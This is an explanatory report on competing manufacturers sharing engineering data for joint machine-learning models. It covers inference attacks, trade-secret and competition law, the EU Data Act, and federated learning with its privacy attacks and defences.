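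A process rule that appears in every record is harder to protect. Suppose all 10,000 of a firm's milling programs leave 0.3 mm of metal for a final cut after the part has cooled. A model trained on them to write milling programs will probably do the same. A rival can generate 500 programs, notice that most of them pause for cooling before the final cut, and conclude that this is the firm's standard practice, even if it cannot reconstruct any of the original programs.

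Hiding individual records does not protect the rule, because deleting any one program would leave the rule in the other 9,999. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, say that differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual contributions, gives only limited protection against inferences about a whole dataset. Adding enough noise to hide everything one firm contributed would protect the rule, but the model could then learn little that only that firm knows.

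In their earlier paper, Huang and colleagues accept that a model cannot keep every property of its training data confidential and still be useful. They are fairly optimistic because the sensitive properties are often unrelated to the model's task. A customer-service model, for instance, can answer questions without revealing how much the customers earn. A maintenance model could likewise conceal the pump maker's share of seawater customers with little loss of usefulness. But a model that concealed the final-cut rule would write worse programs, because that rule is part of what makes them good.

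### How much a partner could find out

Rivals who train a model together are better placed to attack it than outsiders are. They may hold the whole model, they know how it was trained, and they have similar data for building shadow models. According to *DECIFR* (2026), which deals with chip images, most attacks on federated learning assume that the attacker has such data or can tamper with the training. The paper calls this assumption often unrealistic because good chip data are scarce and proprietary. A competing chip maker, however, would have its own data, though usually not its partner's records.

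| Attack | What the attacker needs | Would a rival in the partnership have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a machine's log was in the training set | The log itself and similar logs | Similar logs, but seldom the log itself |
| Testing whether a partner has studied an alloy or molecule | A list of candidates and similar data | Usually |
| Estimating the share of records with some property | Many queries, and often similar data | Usually |
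| Extracting a design | A generative model, and the training instruction or part of the design | Perhaps the format of the instructions, but seldom their exact wording |

A rival may also be able to infer a missing part of a record. Yang and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers used a medical model and a patient's height, age and weight to infer genetic traits. A rival can buy a pump and measure nearly everything about it, but not, for example, how the maker heat-treated the shaft. If the shared model takes the heat treatment as an input, the rival could enter each plausible treatment and see which prediction best matches the pump's known performance. Several treatments may fit equally well, though, and a metallurgist who cuts the shaft open might get a better answer.

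Many firms in Bitkom's survey feared accidentally passing on trade secrets. The fear is well founded for copied files, since buyers on a data market often receive the data themselves. The experiments suggest a narrower risk for a model that only predicts failures. A partner could probably learn something about the mix of another firm's records and might confirm a few guesses about what that firm is working on, but would have little chance of obtaining a complete design. The risk is greater for a model that writes designs or milling programs. None of these experiments used data from competing machine builders, and most reported the best result from several attacks, so the rates are only a rough guide to what a pump maker should expect.

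The damage also depends on what the rival already knows. A model that generates artificial chip images has to learn basic transistors and minimum-width wiring, but *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) points out that these are standard building blocks and that the proprietary information lies in the specific circuit. Much of a pump's design is also familiar to rivals. Flange dimensions follow published standards, and two makers may buy the same bearing from the same supplier. Once a pump is on sale, a competitor can also measure the shape of its impeller. The earlier versions that failed were never sold, so records of them may stay valuable long after the finished design has stopped being a secret.

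## What trade-secret law and competition law change

If a pump maker's records of failed designs reach a rival, the pump maker can sue, and that threat may deter the rival from using them. The argument for refusing to pool data is that a lawsuit does not repair the damage. How far that is true depends on whether the records still count as a trade secret after a partner has trained a model on them, and whether the pump maker can prove what the partner did.

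### The tests for a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers engineering information of every kind if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets much the same conditions. People who normally deal with such information must not generally know it or have ready access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and the firm lawfully controlling it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

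A collection of data can pass these tests even if its individual parts would not. Ten years of vibration logs with failure dates may be worth a lot to a rival, even though a single reading is worth nothing. Neither law protects a firm from a rival that discovers the same information independently or learns it by buying a pump and taking it apart.

Whether precautions are reasonable depends on the value of the information and the cost of guarding it. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, had given drawings of parts to outside machine shops under confidentiality agreements, and many shops kept their copies. After a competitor was found to have some of the drawings, a trial judge ruled that Rockwell had been too careless. The appeals court reversed the ruling because tighter control would have cost money and slowed production, and a jury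 had to weigh these drawbacks against the risk.

For AI projects, Foley's *Legal Considerations for IP in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) recommends approved tools, tiered access, confidentiality agreements and contractual bans on training, partly because these help a firm show a US court that it protected its secrets. It also advises manufacturers to share "only what is necessary, and no more". This advice is hard to follow when training a joint model, because nobody knows in advance which records will improve it.

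A company can share a trade secret with a partner without losing legal protection. In *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), a company that recovered carbide from scrap had told two other firms how it modified its furnaces. A US appeals court held that the modifications could still be a trade secret because the company had told only a few firms and had done so to further its own business. Publishing a secret, however, ends its secrecy. If three firms train a joint model under a confidentiality agreement, their records can stay secret. But if they then sell access to the model without restricting how customers use its answers, a competitor could query it and lawfully work out some of the know-how.

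### A partner leaves, and its model is suspiciously good

Suppose a supplier hardens steel pump shafts. After years of trials, it knows which temperatures, holding times and cooling rates keep each type of steel from warping. It and a competitor train a joint model that predicts how far a shaft will warp under given settings. The competitor leaves after a year. Nine months later, it is winning orders with its own model, which is almost as accurate as the joint one.

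| Issue | What the supplier would have to show | What the former partner could answer |
|---|---|---|
| The secret | Which settings it claims, and that the trade did not generally know them | The settings are in a handbook, or a metallurgist can infer them from a finished shaft |
| Its protection | Access limits and confidentiality terms | The supplier gave the same settings to customers without any conditions |
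| The misuse | The new model draws on the settings or the joint model, and the contract did not allow this | It ran its own trials, or the contract let it keep the model |
| The damage | Orders it lost, or profits the partner made from the secret | Customers switched because of price or delivery times |

The misuse is usually the hardest of these to prove. Suppose the competitor had 300 records of its own when it left, and a model trained on those alone was off by 0.20 mm on average. Its new model is off by 0.09 mm. If error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the competitor would need

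$$300\times\left(\frac{0.20}{0.09}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}480$$

records to reach that accuracy alone. If it hardens 200 comparable shafts a year and kept recording them after it left, it would have about 450, which would give an error of 0.16 mm.

US courts sometimes infer that a defendant used a secret because it had access to the secret and its product is similar, and this calculation would support such an inference. But a better sensor or a different type of model could also explain the improvement. So could an engineer who learned from the joint project that the cooling rate matters more than the holding time. The EU directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work, and it can be hard to tell whether what the engineer knows counts as experience or as the supplier's secret.

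Training spreads the influence of the supplier's heat-treatment settings over many parameters, each of which also depends on other records, so the supplier can't simply compare two files as it could with a stolen drawing. If the competitor trained the joint model further on its own data, the parameters changed again. The competitor could also have used the joint model to predict the warping of thousands of invented shafts and trained a new model on those predictions. The new model might then share no parameter with the joint one, and the competitor would never have handled the supplier's records.

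Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. It may be more useful here as evidence than as an attack, because the supplier already has the records it wants to test for. The supplier would still need access to the competitor's model. Even a clear match would show only that the records influenced the model, which is not a breach if the contract allowed the competitor to keep the model it had trained.

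Much therefore depends on what a court will order the other side to hand over. US litigants can demand training logs, code and emails before trial, while claimants in much of continental Europe have far narrower rights to such documents. A lawsuit also exposes the secret a little further. The EU directive lets judges restrict access to the evidence, but at least one person from each party must have access, so someone at the competitor may see the settings in dispute.

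If the supplier wins, courts can order compensation and forbid further use. US regulators have also made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement over consumer privacy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app developer Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures. Deleting the competitor's model would remove the competitor's technical advantage, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from using the model.

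In the inequality from the first section, $r$ is the fraction of the damage that the law restores. Suppose the supplier has a 50% chance of noticing misuse and a 40% chance of then proving it, and would recover 80% of its loss if it won. Then $r$ is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, before legal costs. With the first section's values, the supplier would contribute only if $r$ were above 0.5. But the threat of a lawsuit may also deter partners from misusing the data. If it cut the probability of a damaging leak from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected loss would fall to about €1.7 million even at $r = 0.16$, and the supplier would join. The law may therefore help the supplier more by deterring misuse than by compensating for it.

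### What a contract can settle in advance

A contract can spare the supplier some of these problems by defining misuse more clearly than the general law does. Foley recommends that the contract separate background data, which each party already had, from foreground data, which the collaboration produces, and that it allocate the rights in models trained on shared data.

The clause on training rights has to cover the joint model's outputs as well as the records. Otherwise the competitor could train on those outputs and argue that it never used the supplier's data. The parties can also limit the field of use, for example to pump shafts, so that neither may use the model to sell heat treatment to aircraft makers.

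Ownership is less clear, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects a model's parameters. The partners therefore have to rely mainly on secrecy and on agreed rules about who may copy, modify or sell the model. A contract binds only those who sign it, so Foley advises passing the contract's obligations on to subcontractors, such as the software company that runs the training.

The partners have to decide whether a firm that leaves can keep the shared model. Taking the model away prevents the firm from carrying the others' know-how with it, but firms may hesitate to join if their production could come to depend on a model they would have to give up. The partners could instead let the firm keep a frozen copy for its own plants, but forbid it to train the copy further or use the copy's outputs to train another model. They also have to decide whether the remaining firms may keep using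 a model trained on the departing firm's records.

Foley suggests requiring partners to delete or anonymise data when a contract ends. Deleting the heat-treatment records would not change the trained model, and removing the supplier's name from them would leave the settings, which are the valuable part. To remove the records' influence reliably, the partners would have to retrain the model without them or return to a version saved before the supplier joined. Either can be expensive, so the partners need to agree who pays.

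Audit rights help prove misuse. The partners could require a firm that leaves to keep a list of the data used to train any competing model for three years, and agree that a court may presume misuse if the list is missing. An auditor could then check the list instead of trying to infer from the model's parameters how it was trained. However, a low cap on liability can remove much of this benefit. If a contract limits damages to €1 million and a leak costs the supplier €20 million, the supplier recovers at most 5% of its loss.

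### Data that EU manufacturers must share

Manufacturers in the EU can no longer freely choose whether to share some of their data. The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, requires them to give users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A waterworks with a networked pump can ask for the pump's vibration readings and have them sent to a repair firm or even a rival pump maker. The rival could use the readings to service the pump, but the Act forbids using them to develop a competing product.

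The Act covers data that a product records in use, which excludes most design data, such as the CAD models and flow simulations that engineers create. Manufacturers also don't have to give third parties test data from products not yet on the market, unless a contract allows it. A pump maker therefore keeps control of its archived data on failed prototypes. The Act also gives customers some say in a vendor's arrangement, because a machine maker needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data from the machine. In practice, that permission may be a line in the standard terms of sale.

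If the requested data contain trade secrets, the manufacturer must first agree on confidentiality measures with the recipient, and it can withhold the data if there is no agreement. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), the manufacturer may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances and case by case. To do so, it must show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite all possible safeguards, and notify the national authority.

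In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further ground for refusal as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Suppose the waterworks wants its data sent to a service company whose parent is in a country that protects trade secrets poorly. Under a draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the pump maker could refuse if it demonstrated a high risk that its trade secrets would be unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. This would also apply to companies in the EU under foreign control, but a manufacturer could not routinely refuse every company from a particular country.

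Governments and businesses disagree about how far this should go. A position paper from SP ČR (2026), the Czech industry confederation, calls for excluding trade secrets from the Data Act altogether. But the Czech government, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, objected that the draft would make the exemptions widely applicable. In Parliament, the legal affairs committee's draft opinion would delete the new ground for refusal, and the internal market committee's draft opinion would bar refusals based on "generalised assumptions" about a country or type of recipient, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

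The June draft did not have enough support to go to a meeting of the member states' ambassadors (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expected Parliament to settle its own in February 2027, after which the two sides can start negotiating. The amendment was therefore still pending in December 2026, and the stricter existing test applied.

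### When sharing itself breaks the law

Competitors who willingly share data have to consider competition law. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition, and exchanging information can be enough to violate it. If two pump makers tell each other next year's prices, each can raise its own with less fear that the other will undercut it, even if they never agree to do so.

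In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, which means it need not prove that they affected competition. These include exchanges about planned prices, future output and future product features that matter to customers. For other exchanges, it assesses the likely effects, which depend on how concentrated the market is, how old and detailed the data are, and how often firms exchange them.

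A rival can learn little about future prices from a log of when a bearing failed. But logs from every milling machine in a factory show how busy the factory is, and a rival that knows the pump maker has no spare capacity can raise its own prices more safely. Cycle times and scrap rates could also help it estimate the pump maker's costs.

Engineers can also break competition law by cooperating, even if they never discuss prices. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The companies had agreed at technical meetings on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid and had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had no concerns about some other parts of their cooperation, including the joint development of software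 for dosing the fluid. A joint model that predicts when a pump will fail resembles that software, but manufacturers would be acting like the cartel if they also agreed not to sell any pump more efficient than the model first recommended.

The guidelines advise that participants in a data pool should in principle see only their own information and the final, aggregated information of the others. An independent manager bound by strict confidentiality can run the pool, which should collect only the information its legitimate purpose requires. A pump maker that contributes machine logs could follow this advice by removing dates and order numbers if the model does not need them.

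A pool can also raise competition concerns by keeping firms out. Insurance Ireland, an association of insurers, ran a shared database of claims, and the Commission was concerned that it had arbitrarily delayed or denied access to some companies. In 2022, the association committed to fair and non-discriminatory access. Two small pump makers can probably choose their partners freely, but the leading firms in a market may not be allowed to exclude a rival that needs their data to compete. That would rule out some of the closed groups that were most profitable in the economic models.

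Joint training may also qualify for an EU exemption for research and development. The exemption covers competitors whose combined market share is no higher than 25%, and one of its conditions is that all parties get full access to the final results. Schemes that give smaller contributors a weaker model would therefore have difficulty meeting that condition. They could still be lawful, but the firms would have to assess that themselves.

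US courts judge most exchanges of information by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, unless the exchange is part of a price-fixing agreement. Under guidelines from 2000, the authorities would not normally challenge collaborations with at most 20% of the market, which gave firms some certainty. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they no longer provided reliable guidance, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance and asked specifically about information and data sharing. The FTC acknowledged at the time that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance. The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

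Firms have two other options in the meantime. A US law on cooperative research lets partners who notify the authorities of a joint research venture limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim. Firms can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), several antitrust experts recommended such letters for AI developers that want to cooperate on safety, and one of them asked for prompt replies.

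This uncertainty helps explain why 42% of the firms in Bitkom's survey that offered no data were unsure whether sharing was legal. A large company can pay specialists to find out, but for two machine shops, the legal advice may cost more than the joint model would save.

### Does it help if the raw data stay at home?

Competitors may avoid much of this risk if they train a model without showing one another their records, as in federated learning. The legal concern is that exchanging information makes it easier for firms to coordinate, but a pump maker that receives only a merged model does not see its rival's order dates or machine hours. The arrangement also fits the Commission's advice on data pools, because each firm sees only its own records and a combined result.

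The opposing argument is that competition law applies however companies share information, including through an intermediary or a shared algorithm. A model update or a finished model can still reveal something about a rival's business, such as its share of seawater pumps. Some models would be a problem even if they leaked nothing. For example, if two pump makers jointly trained a model to recommend prices and both followed it, they could end up charging more.

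A US case about rental housing supports part of each argument. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. Under the settlement announced in November 2025, the software may not use such data to calculate rents, but RealPage may train its models on confidential data that is at least twelve months old. The department did not treat all training on competitors' data as unlawful, but it restricted training even where the landlords never saw one another's records.

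For a model that predicts bearing failures, keeping each manufacturer's raw data on its own systems probably removes most of the concern about information exchange, as long as the updates and the model reveal little about output or costs. It doesn't reduce that concern for a model that recommends prices or production volumes, and it doesn't make it lawful for dominant firms to shut out a competitor.

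## Federated learning and the protections added to it

Federated learning lets pump makers keep their records in-house and exchange only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term and its standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They wanted to train models on what people typed and photographed on their phones without collecting that data.

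### One round of federated averaging

A coordinator, which may be one of the firms or an outside company, runs the training in rounds:

1. The coordinator sends every firm the current model.
2. Each firm trains that model on its own records, usually going through them several times.
3. Each firm sends back its changed parameters.
4. The coordinator averages them, weighting each firm by its share of the records.
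5. The average becomes the starting model for the next round.

In symbols, if firm $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ records and returns the parameter $w_k$, the new value is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k$$

Suppose pump makers A, B and C have 600, 300 and 100 records. After local training, one of the model's parameters stands at 2.0 at A, 3.0 at B and 5.0 at C. The coordinator calculates

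$$\frac{600\times 2.0 + 300\times 3.0 + 100\times 5.0}{1000} = \frac{1200+900+500}{1000} = 2.6$$

It does the same for every other parameter, and there may be thousands or billions of them. All three firms then start the next round from 2.6.

The models' common starting point matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. The averaged network was far worse than either original when the two had started from different random values, but clearly better than both when they had started from the same values. A likely reason is that two networks can do the same job with their parts in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated parameters. Two pump makers therefore can't just average the models they already have.

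### A few companies instead of millions of phones

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes training across devices from training across organisations. Training across devices can involve up to ten billion devices, most of which take part at most once, and at least 5% of those in a round typically drop out. Training across organisations usually involves 2 to 100 participants, which are almost always online, are identified by name and can take part in every round.

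With few participants, pump makers can more easily choose their partners, sign contracts with them and sue them. But each firm holds a large share of the data, so the average changes more when one drops out. If A's connection fails in the round above, the average of the other two is 1400/400 = 3.5 instead of 2.6.

The timing of an absence matters too. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that a participant joining only for the last two rounds can improve the model more than one that contributes only in early rounds, because later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier. This complicates the founders' rights discussed above, since a pump maker that joins first and leaves early has taken the greater risk, but little of its contribution may remain in the finished model.

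Much of the research is of limited use to companies. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federated learning projects and compared their answers with the 200 most cited papers. The papers concentrated on sending less data and coping with differences between datasets, but few interviewees regarded communication as a major problem. They had more trouble establishing trust, making a business case and finding out what privacy law required. One, who worked for a platform provider, called the main bottlenecks "often organizational or contractual rather than technical". Most of the applied projects were in healthcare and finance, where many partners are not direct competitors, so incentives may be an even bigger obstacle for pump makers.

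### When the firms' data differ

Differences in the kind of data participants hold can reduce accuracy much more than differences in the amount, which the weights account for. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) divided four public datasets among simulated participants in various ways. When only the number of records varied, accuracy mostly stayed about the same. When the participants had very different mixes of categories, as if one pump maker had logged mainly bearing failures and another mainly leaking seals, accuracy under federated averaging fell by 10 to 36 percentage points.

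The worked round shows how this can happen. If A and B sell pumps for clean water and C sells pumps for slurry, 5.0 may be the right value for slurry, but the shared model moves C to 2.6. C could then predict its pumps' failures less accurately than with a model trained on its data alone. *Structural Negative Transfer in Federated Graph Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the participants at greatest risk are often newcomers with sparse or unusual data, and that the usual way of reporting results makes the harm easy to miss. C should therefore test each version of the shared model on its own slurry logs, whatever the group's average result.

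One remedy is to give each firm a shared model plus its own correction. *Personalized Federated Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Privacy-Preserving Modeling of Heterogeneous Distributed Systems* (2026) applied this to force curves from a metal press, recorded during normal operation and with four kinds of fault. After training on about 14% of the data, the model classified every test curve correctly. The drug makers in the next section also kept part of their model private.

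If the data are similar enough, federated training can work nearly as well as training on pooled data. In *Federated Learning for Distributed CNC Tool Wear Prediction*, Khan, Stallmann and colleagues (2026) divided records of seven milling inserts among three imaginary sites, with three inserts at site A and two each at B and C. They predicted the wear of three other inserts, once from sensor readings and once from photographs of the cutting edge.

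| Training | Average error, sensors | Average error, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All records in one place | 16.4 µm | 18.1 µm |
| Federated | 17.9 µm | 18.7 µm |
| Site A alone | 19.2 µm | 30.0 µm |
| Site B alone | 33.3 µm | 35.7 µm |
| Site C alone | 27.6 µm | 52.7 µm |

In a study by Khan and colleagues, federated training beat every site's own model and did nearly as well as training on pooled data. But all the records came from one public dataset, and the researchers left out four sets of records because the tools had cut a different material, a difference that would be common between real machine shops.

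Federated training also improved predictions in other engineering tests. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026), it reduced prediction error at three chemical plants by 63%, 78% and 50% compared with training alone. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) predicted how many more cycles an engine would run before it failed. On one dataset, the federated model's typical error was 17.7 cycles, compared with 36.5 for the worst of ten models trained alone. The gains were smaller on a dataset with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault, where a model trained on all the pooled data was still clearly more accurate than the federated one.

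### How an update can reveal a record

McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that participants still have to trust the server to some extent. In ordinary federated averaging, the server sees each firm's update separately, and in the simplest case a single division is enough to recover one of the firm's records from its update.

Suppose a model predicts how far a milled bore will deviate from its target size. The prediction is $ws + b$, where $s$ is the cutting speed, and the firm takes one training step on a single record with a speed of 120 m/min. The step depends on two gradients, which indicate how the squared error changes with $w$ and with $b$. If the model's prediction is off by $e = 0.05$, they are

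$$2es = 2\times 0.05\times 120 = 12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2e = 0.1$$

The coordinator divides 12 by 0.1 to get the speed, 120. It also knows $w$, $b$ and now $e$, so it can calculate the deviation the firm measured.

Training on several records at once mixes their values in the result. If the firm adds a second record with a speed of 80 and an error of 0.10, the averaged gradients are 14 and 0.15. Dividing the first by the second gives 93.3, a speed at which the firm never cut.

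For larger models, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which works by guessing and adjusting. It starts with an invented record, calculates the gradient that this record would have produced, and changes the record until the two gradients match. It looks for the $x$ and $y$ that minimise

$$d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\ \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

where $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the real record and its label, $L$ is the model's error and $d$ measures how far apart the gradients are. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), researchers have extended these attacks from single images to large batches, to updates collected over many rounds and to text.

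### When gradient inversion works

An attack's success depends heavily on whether the coordinator only watches or also interferes. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) studied a coordinator that follows the rules but tries to reconstruct the images behind the updates. The tests made this easier by using a single image for each update and giving the attacker its label. Of five modern image classifiers, only one yielded a partly recognisable picture. Three systems that locate objects in images yielded nothing useful when trained in the normal way.

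Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in this result. The research team did not give the attacker a model of what the training images usually look like, although such a model can make attacks much stronger. The team leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of data.

Sensor logs may be more exposed. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that forecast a series of readings, such as a household's electricity use. They reconstructed the readings with half to a tenth of the error of earlier attacks, except on recurrent networks, which compress past readings into a running summary and so lose detail. The attack required similar data from another source, which a competing pump maker would have.

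In the most worrying result for engineering data, a dishonest coordinator recovered all 2,048 records in one participant's table of numbers exactly, in 11 rounds (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *No More Guessing*). The records came from a dataset on personal incomes, but a table of cutting speeds, feed rates and measured deviations has the same form.

In simplified terms, the coordinator alters the model before sending it out so that one unit in the network responds only to records with a cutting speed above 100, and the next only to those above 110. Subtracting the second unit's gradient from the first's leaves only the contribution of records between 100 and 110. If there is one such record, the division shown above recovers it exactly. If there are several, the coordinator chooses narrower limits for the next round. It uses an algebraic test to identify when a record stands alone, so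 it also knows which reconstructions are correct. The actual method sorts records by a weighted sum of all their entries instead of by speed, and tests up to 1,000 limits at a time.

The attack in the main experiment needed a small, simple network and participants that sent one gradient for all their records and accepted any model they received without checking it. Valadi and colleagues leave out cheating coordinators partly because earlier research found that participants can detect such tampering. Diana and colleagues, however, say their altered parameters can look realistic, though they did not test the attack systematically against added protections. Until someone does, a pump maker with tabular data has good reason to care who runs the server.

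Even an uncertain risk of leakage can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The data protection authority concluded that the updates might contain sensitive information that a partner could reconstruct, and the pilot went no further. The authority has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks.

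### Hiding single updates in a sum

Secure aggregation shows the coordinator only the sum of the firms' contributions, which is all it needs. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. In the round above, A and B might agree on 25, A and C on 15, and B and C on 5.

| Firm | True contribution | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
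| A | 1200 | +25, +15 | 1240 |
| B | 900 | −25, −5 | 870 |
| C | 500 | −15, +5 | 490 |
| Sum | 2600 | 0 | 2600 |

The coordinator divides 2600 by 1,000 records and gets 2.6 as before. It no longer knows what any firm contributed, though the masks in this example are so small that it could still make a good guess. Real systems draw masks from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that a masked value could stand for anything. This can reduce precision. *Perfectly-Private Analog Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a variant that avoids much of the loss, and its results came close to those of unprotected averaging in a test with a few organisations.

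If C's connection fails after the others have sent their numbers, the masks no longer cancel. The numbers from A and B add up to 2110 instead of 2100. A and B then have to reveal the masks they shared with C, +15 and −5, so that the coordinator can subtract the extra 10.

When only two partners take part, secure aggregation can't hide either one's update from the other. Suppose the sum of A's and B's parameters, each weighted by its number of records, is 2100 for 900 records. A subtracts its own contribution of 1200 and its 600 records, then divides the remaining 900 by the remaining 300 records to find that B's parameter was 3.0. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because A needs the merged model to continue training. A can then try gradient inversion on B's update, just as a coordinator could.

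With three firms, A learns only the combined contribution of B and C, but if C shares its own figures with A, B is exposed again. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) argues that secure aggregation at least prevents anyone from tracing a leak to a particular participant. That may be too optimistic for a small group of manufacturers, because if only one of three machine shops works with titanium, everyone knows whose titanium data has leaked.

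Homomorphic encryption achieves a similar result by having the firms encrypt their updates, which the coordinator adds up without being able to decrypt them. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) considers arrangements in which the coordinator isn't allowed to learn even the merged model. This would suit pump makers that hire a software company as coordinator and don't want it to keep a copy of the model. The firms still decrypt the result, so if there are only two, each can subtract its own update to work out the other's.

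Hiding the updates also makes it harder to pay firms for them. Several of the payment schemes described earlier depend on how much each firm improved the model, which the coordinator can no longer observe directly. The coordinator may have to rely on scores from the participants, and *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* assumes participants will inflate their own scores and undermine those of others if they can.

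### Sabotage by a participant

A partner can also damage the joint model. If C returned 50 instead of 5.0, the average would rise from 2.6 to 7.1. If it returned 5.0 but claimed 1,000 records instead of 100, the average would be 7100/1900, or about 3.7. A coordinator that sees each update would probably notice the inflated value but might miss the inflated record count.

C would gain little from either, since it would receive the same bad model. A backdoor would be more useful to a competitor because the model works normally except in cases the saboteur has chosen. C could train its copy to rate one brand of bearing as healthy regardless of the vibration. If only B buys that brand, C loses nothing, and B finds out when the bearings fail. Pustozerova and Mayer consider backdoors one of the biggest challenges in federated learning because the participants' data are secret, so nobody can check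 what a firm trained on.

The available defences rely on checking the updates instead. AEPD's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a joint briefing by the Spanish and EU data protection authorities, describes searching for updates that differ statistically from the others, and testing whether the merged model gets better or worse when it includes a particular firm's update. With either method, it is hard to tell sabotage from an honest difference. An update from the only slurry specialist will look unusual, and so will one from a firm that recorded its measurements in inches.

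These defences also conflict with secure aggregation, which hides the updates they examine. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) has each institution limit the size of its update before masking it, and lets the institutions check that the server added the updates correctly. But it claims no protection against poisoned updates or backdoors. A saboteur could skip the step that limits its update.

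Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation by Shejwalkar and co-workers that found several sabotage methods to be much weaker under realistic conditions than in the original experiments. *Federated learning in food research* (2024) adds that a small group of carefully selected participants is less likely to include a malicious one. But a saboteur among three pump makers has far more weight in the average than one phone among thousands, and a competitor also has a motive for sabotage.

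### Differential privacy

Neither federated averaging nor secure aggregation limits what someone can learn from the finished model, for example through the membership tests described earlier. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), guidance from a British government unit, therefore suggests combining federated learning with differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

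$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including a particular vibration log makes any result at most 1.1 times as likely. The limit is 2.7 with $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 3,000 with $\varepsilon = 8$, which is a very weak formal guarantee. In the earlier membership test, the model's error was 7.4 times as likely if the log had been in the training set. A method with $\varepsilon = 1$ rules out evidence that strong. Most systems for training neural networks use a slightly weaker definition, which allows the limit to fail with a tiny probability.

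The method meets the condition by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise. Suppose three firms publish the average of 1,000 readings, each between 0 and 10. Changing one reading can move the average by at most 0.01. A standard method then adds noise with an average size of $0.01/\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the published figure is typically off by 0.01, which is negligible on a scale of 0 to 10.

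If A wants to hide everything it contributed, the noise has to be large enough to mask a change to all 600 of its readings. Such a change could move the average by 6, so the noise would also average 6, which would make the result useless on a scale that only goes up to 10. A little noise can hide everything a single phone contributes when a million phones take part, because each one barely affects the result. A manufacturer among three has too much influence for this, so in practice it will usually have to settle for protecting single records.

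Noise has one advantage over masks: it works even with only two partners. If A subtracts its own contribution from the sum, it is left with B's update plus the noise that B added before sending it.

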